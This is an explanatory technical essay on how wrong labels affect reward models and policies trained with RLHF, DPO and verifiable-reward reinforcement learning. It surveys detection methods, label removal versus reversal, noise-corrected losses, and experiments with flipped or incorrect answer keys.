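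AI labels are attractive because they cost less than human labels. *HRLAIF* reports costs of ¥0.35 per prompt for AI labelling and ¥6.3 per pair for labelling by three human annotators. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume that an AI label with human guidance costs $0.05 and a human label costs $0.50.

If labeling errors were independent, AI labels at a tenth of the price of human labels would be much better value. Assuming the gold labels are correct, one unaided human label is worth about 1.5 labels from language models alone on objective pairs and 4 on subjective pairs, based on the factor (1 − 2ε)². But a language model tends to misjudge similar pairs in the same way, and buying more of its labels doesn't correct these errors. Human annotators also share biases, but they differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

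### Using a few expert labels

Specialists are too expensive to label everything, so a developer may have a few thousand expert labels and many more crowd votes. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on all 155,577 crowd-labelled Arena pairs and tested it on the science, mathematics and coding set. Its loss was 0.663, compared with 0.693 for guessing. When they used 6,796 trusted pairs from that domain to weight the Arena pairs, the loss fell to 0.557.

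Accuracy isn't reported here, but it can be roughly estimated from the loss. If a model is well calibrated and equally confident about every pair, a loss of 0.663 means it is right 62% of the time, and a loss of 0.557 means about 75%. Part of the improvement probably comes from giving more weight to Arena prompts about science and code, which would help even if every vote were correct.

The alternative is to train on the expert pairs directly. The team started with 33,000 Arena pairs and tried several budgets of expert-domain pairs, up to 6,796. At every budget, the best result came from setting aside 250 pairs to choose the weights and training on the rest. A small expert set can therefore be more useful for choosing the weights than as extra training data.

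Driss and colleagues offer a proof of why this might happen, in a simplified setting. They consider linear regression on cheap labels, half of which are correct and half of which contain an error of size δ tied to an irrelevant feature. A model trained on all the cheap labels and then fine-tuned on a handful of correct ones keeps an error of at least

c · δ²

however many cheap labels there are. The constant c shrinks as the number of correct labels grows, but a few of them can't undo what the model learned from the rest. If the developer instead picks the subset of cheap labels that leads to the best predictions on the correct ones, the error goes to zero as the cheap pool grows. The proof assumes a search through every possible subset, which is impossible in practice, and enough clean labels to fill the subset. In a domain where the crowd is nearly always wrong, there would be no good subset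 to find.

### Learning from a weaker labeller

As language models improve, they will increasingly learn from judges who are less capable than they are. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which followed work by Burns and colleagues in 2023, tests whether a strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes the usual design for reward models. A weak reward model learns from trusted labels and then labels new pairs, and a stronger student model trains on those new labels. A third model, as large as the student, trains on trusted labels to show how well the student could have done. This paper and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) study what happens when the data change between training and use.

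In the 2025 paper's version, the weak model scores both responses and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. This process is deterministic, so ρ(x), in the notation used earlier, is either 0 or 1, and the label for a given pair is always right or always wrong. The student can outperform the weak model only if it doesn't learn the weak model's mistakes. It is likely to avoid learning them if they are scattered among similar pairs with correct labels, but likely to learn them if they follow a simple rule, such as preferring longer answers.

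The results of *CHEEMS* allow a similar comparison, although it was not designed to test this. The table shows accuracy on the human-labelled benchmark. The reward models and one of the judges are based on Qwen2.5-72B.

| Judge | Prompts from public datasets | Instructions from users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 64.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, judging directly | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 77.8% | 74.3% |
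| Reward model trained on human labels | 85.2% | 82.3% |

The reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat GPT-4o on both sets of prompts. On the public prompts, it closed about 65% of the gap between GPT-4o and the reward model trained on human labels, but it closed only 17% on the users' instructions. One likely reason it beat GPT-4o is that GPT-4o's comparisons sometimes form loops, which a reward model can't reproduce because it gives each response a single score. It has to average over the contradictions instead. The model could also judge responses well before it was trained on any labels, at least on the public prompts.

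Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. In the pairs that GPT-4o labelled, the winning response was on average 16% longer than the losing one, compared with 2% in the pairs that people labelled. When Wen and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common, accuracy rose to 79.0% and 76.8%. Filtering GPT-4o's labels with a reward model trained on human labels raised it more, to 83.7% and 82.1%.

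Liu and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter reward model also scored higher on average than the combined vote of the language models that had helped label its data (88.6% against 86.0%). It did better on Arena votes (79.8% against 75.7%), which record human preferences, probably in part because human labels had also guided its training. It did worse on JudgeBench (83.4% against 87.8%), which tests hard questions with a correct answer.

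## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Most developers have a finished dataset and don't know which of its pairs are mislabelled. They lack the human-checked labels that guided Liu and colleagues' filtering, but they can still search for suspect labels automatically, then remove them, reverse them, or change the loss to reduce their effect.

### How to detect a suspect label

One method finds likely labelling errors using only the dataset itself. The developer trains several reward models on it and calculates, for each pair, the average gap between the scores of the labelled winner and the labelled loser. If the average is negative, the models score the loser higher overall, even though they trained on a label favouring the winner. A reward model that hasn't memorised its data scores a pair according to what it learned from similar pairs, so a label that contradicts those pairs tends to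 produce a negative gap. The method therefore can't find errors that similar pairs share. If annotators consistently favour long answers, every model learns to score long answers higher, and the method flags correct labels in pairs where a short answer won.

Outside reward models, which other teams trained on other data, can catch some of these habits, though they have habits of their own. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) uses a committee of six public models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters and all score above 90% on RewardBench. A model votes against a label if it scores the labelled loser higher. One version flags a label when at least four of the six models vote against it, and a stricter version requires all six. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that a single outside reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four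 of five public datasets. It agreed more often with the fifth, which contains coding problems, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to recognise.

A language model can also act as the judge. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both responses from 1 to 10 and flagged the label if the rejected response scored higher. They randomised the order of the responses because such judges can favour whichever comes first.

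Other methods select data by simple heuristics, without checking which response is better. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, using the number of tags as a sign of complexity, and another keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags. A third compares how well a language model predicts the response with and without the prompt. If the prompt doesn't improve the prediction, the response probably has little to do with it. These methods remove poor prompts and irrelevant answers, but a clear prompt with a reversed label can pass all of them.

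These methods take little money or computing time. Yeh and Li estimate that running GPT-4o on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF costs about $350. The committee took less than 6 hours on four H200 GPUs, and training and running an ensemble of eight models took less than 16 hours.

### Ten reward models check their own training data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied the ensemble method to HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the same pairs in different orders. They define a pair's preference strength as the average gap:

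strength = (1/10) · Σ [ rₘ(x, winner) − rₘ(x, loser) ], summed over the ten models m

The preference strength was 9.16 for a pair in which a user asked for a singer's home address and the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave one. It was 0.0027 for a pair in which a user wanted help with a running routine and both responses asked what kind. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength.

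To check whether low strength indicates a wrong label, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Very negative values therefore seem to indicate real mistakes, or at least labels most judges would reject. Pairs just below zero are closer to toss-ups, so although a quarter of the dataset has negative strength, that share is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

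The team then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two groups were right about half the time, and the rest did much better. The model trained on the strongest group wasn't the best, though. Its training loss quickly fell to nearly zero, and Wang and colleagues think it learned superficial patterns that happened to separate the responses.

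The result for the bottom 20% is weak evidence that those labels are wrong. The ensemble selected those pairs because their labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset. A model trained on them alone learns the opposite pattern and will do badly on ordinary validation pairs, even if the labels record sincere minority tastes. GPT-4's relabelling is better evidence of error, because GPT-4 played no part in selecting the pairs.

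Reversing the labels in the bottom 20% turned them into useful training data. For the weakest tenth, label smoothing also reduced the harm. Smoothing replaces a definite label with a mixture:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) · loss(label) + α · loss(flipped label)

At α = 0.5, the mixture weights both responses equally. Smoothing had almost no effect on a group of near-ties, but it helped on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where it kept the scores from moving apart too quickly.

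Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset. In one version they reversed suspect labels, and in another they smoothed the labels of pairs with negative strength. They combined some versions with an adaptive margin, which is meant to push scores further apart on pairs with high strength. On the original validation labels, the standard model and the one with only a margin reached the highest accuracy before declining. On GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, the accuracy of those two models fluctuated, while the versions with reversed or smoothed labels were steadier. The team concludes that the two models had fitted the annotators' mistakes. If GPT-4's labels are the better guide, a developer who looked only at the original validation labels would have picked the wrong model.

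The policies improved as well. The team ran PPO without a KL penalty, which could have hidden a reward model's faults. The policy's distance from its starting point grew steadily with the treated reward models, but suddenly and erratically late in training with the two untreated ones. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with one trained on the standard reward model, using 100 prompts that tried to elicit harmful answers and 100 ordinary requests. The gains were clear on the harmful prompts and smaller on the ordinary ones. The margin-only version also improved on the harmful prompts, so better labels can't fully explain the gains.

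### When to remove a label and when to reverse it

Reversing every flagged label has the same effect as replacing the annotators' labels with the detector's, so it reduces errors only if the detector is more accurate than the annotators. Removing flagged labels works even with a less accurate detector, because two separate judgments, the annotator's and the detector's, agree on each label that remains.

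Suppose the annotators mislabel 15% of pairs and the detector's mistakes are independent of theirs. The last three columns of the table use the factor (1 − 2ε)² to estimate how many clean labels each original pair is worth after treatment.

| Detector's accuracy | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Keep all | Remove flagged | Reverse flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 41% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
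| 90% | 22% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 18.5% | 77% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In the first row, most of the flagged labels are correct. Removing them still lowers the error rate among the remaining pairs from 15% to 4%, which more than makes up for the lost data. Reversing the flagged labels instead raises the error rate to 20%. A detector with 80% accuracy would also agree with 71% of the labels, which is at the low end of the range that Djuhera and colleagues measured.

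A developer can choose to reverse only the labels that the detector is most confident are wrong. If GPT-4 was right about the 500 validation pairs with the lowest preference strength in Wang and colleagues' experiment, reversing their labels would leave an error rate of about 16% among them. Reversing the labels of pairs with a preference strength near zero would not reduce the error rate.

The calculation fails if the detector and the annotators make the same mistakes, because neither treatment affects a wrong label that the detector doesn't flag. Reversal can also turn random noise into systematic error, because the correct labels that a detector wrongly flags usually follow a pattern.

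### A loss that cancels random flips

If flips are random, the developer can leave every label alone and correct for the flip rate in the loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues do this by subtracting the loss for the flipped label instead of adding it, as smoothing does:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss(label) − ε · loss(flipped label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Write L for the loss the pair would have with the right label and M for its loss with the wrong one. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, in which case the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L − εM] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is wrong, L and M change places, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)M − εL] / (1 − 2ε). The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

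[ (1 − ε)²L − ε(1 − ε)M + ε(1 − ε)M − ε²L ] / (1 − 2ε)

The terms in M cancel, leaving L multiplied by [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the average equals L, the clean loss.

For example, if the better response scores one point higher, L is 0.31 and M is 1.31. At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals L. With enough data, minimising this loss leads to the same scores as clean labels would, so it also undoes the distortion that made a reward model rank response A above the better response D in the earlier example. Smoothing instead shrinks score gaps that the flips have already shrunk, which usually preserves the order but makes poor and disastrous answers even harder to tell apart.

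The correction is exact only on average. The two possible values in the example differ by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the loss on a single pair becomes very noisy as ε approaches 0.5. With a one-point gap, the loss averages 0.31, but its standard deviation is 0.67 at ε = 0.2, 2.4 at 0.4 and 5.0 at 0.45. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε doesn't move the minimum. This keeps the noise bounded but shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the developer needs just as much data.

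There is a second source of instability, which is easier to see if s stands for the score of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss for the flipped label is always larger than the loss for the recorded label by exactly s. The corrected loss therefore simplifies to

loss(label) − s · ε / (1 − 2ε)

The second term lowers the loss whenever the model widens the gap, however wide it already is. Across many similar pairs, the wrong labels have the opposite effect, which keeps the gap from growing indefinitely. But a large network that can fit each pair separately can widen every gap in favour of the recorded label, right or wrong, and lower the loss without limit.

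Overestimating ε causes the same problem even without memorisation. If the developer assumes a flip rate e while the true rate is ε, the probability that the fitted model gives to the better response is

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e)

The table shows the fitted gap for a pair with p = 0.8 and a true flip rate of 20%. The correct gap for this pair is 1.39.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
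| 0% (ordinary loss) | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.39 |
| 25% | 1.82 |
| 30% | 2.94 |
| 32% or more | Grows without limit |

Underestimating the error rate ε is safer than overestimating it, because an underestimate still corrects part of the shrinkage. An overestimate affects the clearest pairs first. At p = 0.95, the gap already grows without limit when the assumed rate is 23%. A developer can easily overestimate ε by inferring it from disagreement between annotators, which also includes differences in taste. When the error rate varies between pairs, any single value is too high for the easy pairs and too low for the hard ones.

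Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a reward model under favourable conditions, because they had flipped 40% of the labels themselves and knew the rate. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the gold reward. After PPO, the average gold reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with flipped labels and the ordinary loss. Smoothing raised it to 0.87, and the correction raised it to 0.94, recovering about three-quarters of the drop. For HH-RLHF, where nobody knows the true rate, they trained policies with ε set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. That is well below the 25% rate implied by disagreement between the dataset's annotators and researchers, which would make sense if some of that disagreement reflects taste or if overcorrection is harmful.

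### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li compared removal and reversal in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets with each of 13 methods and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. A reward model called URM, which was not used in the cleaning, scored the policies' answers. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

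| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Committee unanimous, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Committee unanimous, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
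| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Ensemble gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Ensemble gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt relevance, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Relevance gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Relevance gap, reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

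Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against gave the highest score on all four datasets, and no other method beat the uncleaned data on all of them. Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Five of the detection methods were tested both by removing the pairs they flagged and by reversing those pairs' labels, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

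Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many of the flagged prompts were only greetings or vague questions, or asked for product descriptions without saying anything about the products. The responses were generic or invented. Reversing the label can't repair such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

Voting's advantage over a single judge more likely comes from being more accurate on pairs with a real difference than from removing more of the pairs in which both responses are harmful, as they suggest. A single judge that has to choose would reject the label on half of these harmful pairs. A committee's votes on them would be mixed, but their rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models reject its label. If each model were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the committee would remove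 only 34% of such pairs.

On SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models rejected cut the score to about half compared with no cleaning, yet removing a larger set that includes all of those pairs gave the best result. This is hard to explain, because removing part of the larger set shouldn't hurt this much if removing all of it helps. The benchmark doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to random variation between runs.

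The share of data removed also matters. For the two gap methods, which need a threshold, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and concluded that 20–30% is best. GPT-4o's comparisons of the policies mostly support this, but the reward scores don't. The scores peaked at 10% in four of the eight tests, and on UltraFeedback the ensemble method scored lower each time more data was removed. Two of the 30 results below the uncleaned baseline would have been above it with a 10% threshold.

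Training on fewer pairs can raise the score even when nobody has checked the labels. The two prompt-selection methods kept 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, and scored higher than training on the full dataset. Better prompts or a shorter training run might explain this. The benchmark has no control that removes the same number of pairs at random, so it's unclear how much of the committee's gain comes from removing wrong labels. Some of the gain may also come from the imitation stage, where a wrong label gives the policy a bad response to copy.

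Yeh and Li also tested committee removal with seven training algorithms besides DPO. It raised the reward score in 26 of 28 cases, compared with 22 of 28 for selecting complex prompts. But with an algorithm called CPO, the score on HelpSteer2 fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. When four other base models were trained with DPO, committee removal helped in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The method seems more dependable on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, which both contain many pairs about harmful requests.

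The DPO version of the corrected loss, one of the seven algorithms, scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets before cleaning, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. The correction assumes that errors are random and equally common on every pair, and real datasets apparently don't fit that assumption well enough for it to help, at least with the settings used here. Committee removal improved the corrected loss's results on every dataset.

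### When the cleaner and the grader share a bias

All of these scores come from models that may have the same faults as the ones that cleaned the data. If the committee and the grader both have the length bias from the earlier example, the committee will vote against some correct labels that favour short answers, and the developer will remove those pairs. The policy will then learn to write longer answers, and its benchmark score will rise even though its answers have become worse.

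URM didn't vote in the committee, but reward models from different teams can share training data and biases, so Yeh and Li repeated the grading with two others, OffsetBias and QRM. Committee removal again came first on all four datasets under OffsetBias. It came first on only two under QRM, and no cleaning method beat the uncleaned data on UltraFeedback. QRM is also a weak check because a larger model from the same family was on the six-model committee.

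GPT-4o also had two roles, cleaning the data for two of the methods and comparing the finished policies for all 13. It used the same prompt for both tasks, which asks it to consider the level of detail. Using GPT-4o for both didn't give those two methods an obvious advantage. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the policy trained after GPT-4o's removals won or tied only 49% and 47% of its comparisons with the policy trained on uncleaned data. These comparisons are also lenient, because they count ties as successes. After unanimous removal on SafeRLHF, the policy still won or tied 52.5% of the time, even though the reward score had halved.

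Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgement on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found high agreement. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge on that dataset, but 50 prompts are too few to measure the gain. If people compared the two policies directly on those prompts, the standard error of the win rate would be about 7 percentage points. With 400 prompts it would be 2.5 points, enough to detect a lead of 5 points or more. The judges shouldn't know which policy wrote which answer, and the comparison policy should be trained on a random subset of the same size. Comparing answers of similar length separately would show whether the gain only reflects a preference for longer ones.

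Experts could provide better evidence about the cleaning itself by relabeling a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. This would show how many wrong labels a method finds and how many correct ones it removes. Yeh and Li acknowledge that PrefCleanBench can't measure either, and call for a benchmark with partly verified labels. Flipping known labels and counting how many the method catches is cheaper than expert relabeling, but random flips are easier to find than mistakes that follow a pattern.

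Tests with fixed answers avoid a shared bias in grading. Djuhera and colleagues pooled five datasets and kept pairs that had good prompts and labels matching an outside reward model's choice, among other conditions. They then graded the trained policies on 14 benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, mathematics and code. The first filtered mixture was 37% smaller than the best single dataset, and it raised the average from 53.96 to 54.16 for a Llama policy and from 59.56 to 60.48 for a Qwen policy. Adding back 20,000 pairs, mostly for mathematics and code, raised the averages to 56.04 and 62.05. The labels of the added pairs also had to match the reward model's choice, so the second gain came from a better mix of tasks, and for Llama it was much larger than the first. Even the first gain can't be credited to cleaner labels alone, since the mixture also had better prompts and combined several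 datasets.

Tests with fixed answers can't show whether cleaning the labels helped on questions of taste. When annotators disagree because they want different things, a committee that removes the labels it votes against may be removing the minority's preferences rather than errors. Yeh and Li mention this risk. Detecting it would require asking the people whose labels were removed to judge the resulting policy.

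## Policies trained on noisy labels without a reward model

A policy can also learn from labels without a reward model, as in DPO. For mathematics problems, developers can replace the reward model with a list of correct answers. Experiments with these two methods show how much wrong labels harm a policy trained directly on them.

### DPO with up to half of the labels wrong

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early test of DPO at a range of error rates. They used the Reddit summarisation data and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each dataset, they trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters and a much smaller policy with 770 million. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team grouped these at random into four pairs. The gold model's scores determined the right label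 for each pair. The team then added errors in one of three ways:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), as in Sun and colleagues' simulation. A higher γ produces more errors, mostly on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each gold score and labels the pair by the altered scores. These errors also fall mostly on close pairs.

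The team tuned each type of noise to give error rates from 5% to 50% and trained a policy on the resulting labels. They measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's response above the starting model's.

When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but lost more than half when the labels were completely random.

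The earlier factor (1 − 2ε)² helps explain why the damage grows faster at higher flip rates. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% removes 56% of the labels' remaining value, while raising it from 35% to 45% removes 89%. Win rates may also hide some of the early damage, because a policy that beats its starting point on nearly every prompt can get worse without losing many comparisons. Shen and colleagues' reward models showed a similar pattern, so DPO doesn't look much more sensitive to noise than they are, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

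At the same error rate, the three types of noise did similar damage. This is surprising, since mistakes on near-ties should do less harm than mistakes spread evenly over all pairs. None of the three types is systematic, however. Gao and colleagues use Gaussian noise to represent the errors of a reward model, but they draw a new random number for each response. A real reward model tends to make similar errors on similar responses. Their conclusion that the error rate matters more than the type of error therefore applies only to errors that average out.

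Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) reduced the damage. Removing low-confidence pairs helped with certain types of noise. Removing pairs also helped in Yeh and Li's later DPO tests, on a policy ten times larger, when they used a committee of reward models to choose which pairs to drop.

### An answer key instead of a reward model

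In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy attempts problems whose answers the developer already has. A program compares the policy's final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. PPO or GRPO then makes the rewarded responses more probable. The reward can be wrong if the key contains a mistake or if the program treats equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as different.

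In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported that a policy can tolerate many incorrect rewards. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward for every response to a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Without reversals, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed for 40% of the problems, it still reached 72.02%. Training collapsed only at 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 tolerated noise poorly and also learned less from correct rewards.

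Most of Qwen's improvement didn't depend on correct answers, though. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining. Checking the answers therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points, or about two-thirds. This fraction is rough because each score comes from only 500 questions, but the policy looks much less robust by this measure than when 72% is compared with 75%.

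### Why the experiments disagree

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies overestimated this robustness. One of those studies, Shao et al. (2025), trained a model on answers that were all supposed to be wrong and found that it came within 5 points of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program did not recognize that two expressions were equal.

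They then screened the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a second language model judge and manual checks. This removed 16.4% of the problems and left 12,769 with answers that were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong answers, the drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with 100% wrong. They conclude that no level of noise is safe.

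Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards themselves, so mislabelled data can't explain their results. Zhu and Kang object instead that random reversals are unrealistic, because a program with a wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time. That probably made little difference here, because few questions would have come up twice. At 128 questions per step, the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues report cover about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems.

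A more important difference may be which answers earn the reward. Reversing a question's rewards favours every wrong answer to it, and these have little in common, whereas a wrong answer key favours one particular answer. In Zhu and Kang's dataset, the wrong answers came from the base model itself, so it already tended to give them. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, and the policy's responses became less varied.

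The harm also depends on whether the policy ever produces the wrong answer, because a label in RLVR affects training only if the policy can generate a response that matches it (*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, 2026). Random numbers did the most damage as an answer key in Zhu and Kang's tests, even though the policy should rarely match them. They left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The way GRPO scales rewards may be responsible. With random keys, nearly all of the training signal comes from lucky matches. If one response in a group of 16 matches, dividing by the standard deviation gives it almost four times the weight that each correct response gets when half the group is right.

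A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that wrong labels did less harm. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, results for most combinations of model and subject stayed close to those from training on correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, but Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph problems did worse from 50% onwards.

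At low noise rates, the two sets of results are compatible. A loss of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of a score on 500 questions, which is about 2 points, so a researcher could reasonably describe the score as close to the one from clean labels. The steady decline across noise rates is better evidence of harm than any single comparison. At high rates, the results differ more, and correct answers in an unexpected form could be part of the reason. If a model's most frequent answer is right but the checker marks it wrong, Rahman and colleagues' method would put a correct answer into the answer key and count it as noise.

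Zhu and Kang also tested natural mistakes, which are more relevant to developers than artificial ones. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate on test questions that others had verified separately. Real errors often come from ambiguous questions, so they are unlikely to be spread evenly across the data.

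### What the base model can already do

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well it could already do the task before training. They measured this ability by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, then trained models with correct, random or deliberately incorrect rewards. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies. SynLogic contains logic puzzles, and Operation is a category of reasoning problems in the KOR-Bench benchmark.

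| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |

Wu and colleagues classify the base model as already capable in the first three combinations. In these, random rewards improved the model about half as much as correct rewards did. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so this improvement can't have come from the labels. Where the base model was weak, random rewards helped much less or made the model worse, even though correct rewards still helped.

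One rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent benefit of bad rewards to such contamination and notes that the methods fail on the Llama and OLMo model families. Wu and colleagues also found signs of contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But neither model could complete any of the Operation questions, and random rewards improved both models' results on those questions. Contamination may therefore inflate the MATH-500 results, but it can't account for every gain from bad rewards.

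Rahman and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the base model's ability matters, because they changed that ability while keeping the architecture the same. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then improve through RLVR even when 70% of the answer key was wrong, which the standard version could not. Training on the worked solutions alone wasn't enough at that noise level.

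### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a checker makes random errors at a known rate, the developer can try to correct for them, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did for preference labels. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, start with two error rates. A wrong response earns a reward with probability ρ⁺ (a false positive), and a right response misses its reward with probability ρ⁻ (a false negative). If the policy solves a question with probability p, its average reward is

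ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p

When the two rates are equal, this is the flip formula used earlier. The factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ also shrinks the training signal, by half if ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.3. In GRPO the signal shrinks further on hard questions, because the errors increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. At these error rates, about 35% of the signal remains on a question the policy solves 10% of the time.

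A factor below zero would make training favour wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues also study when noise reverses learning rather than just slowing it.

The correction replaces each recorded reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

In the example, a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.4. A right response then receives an average reward of 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1, and a wrong one receives 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0, as they would without errors. This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. They mostly use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

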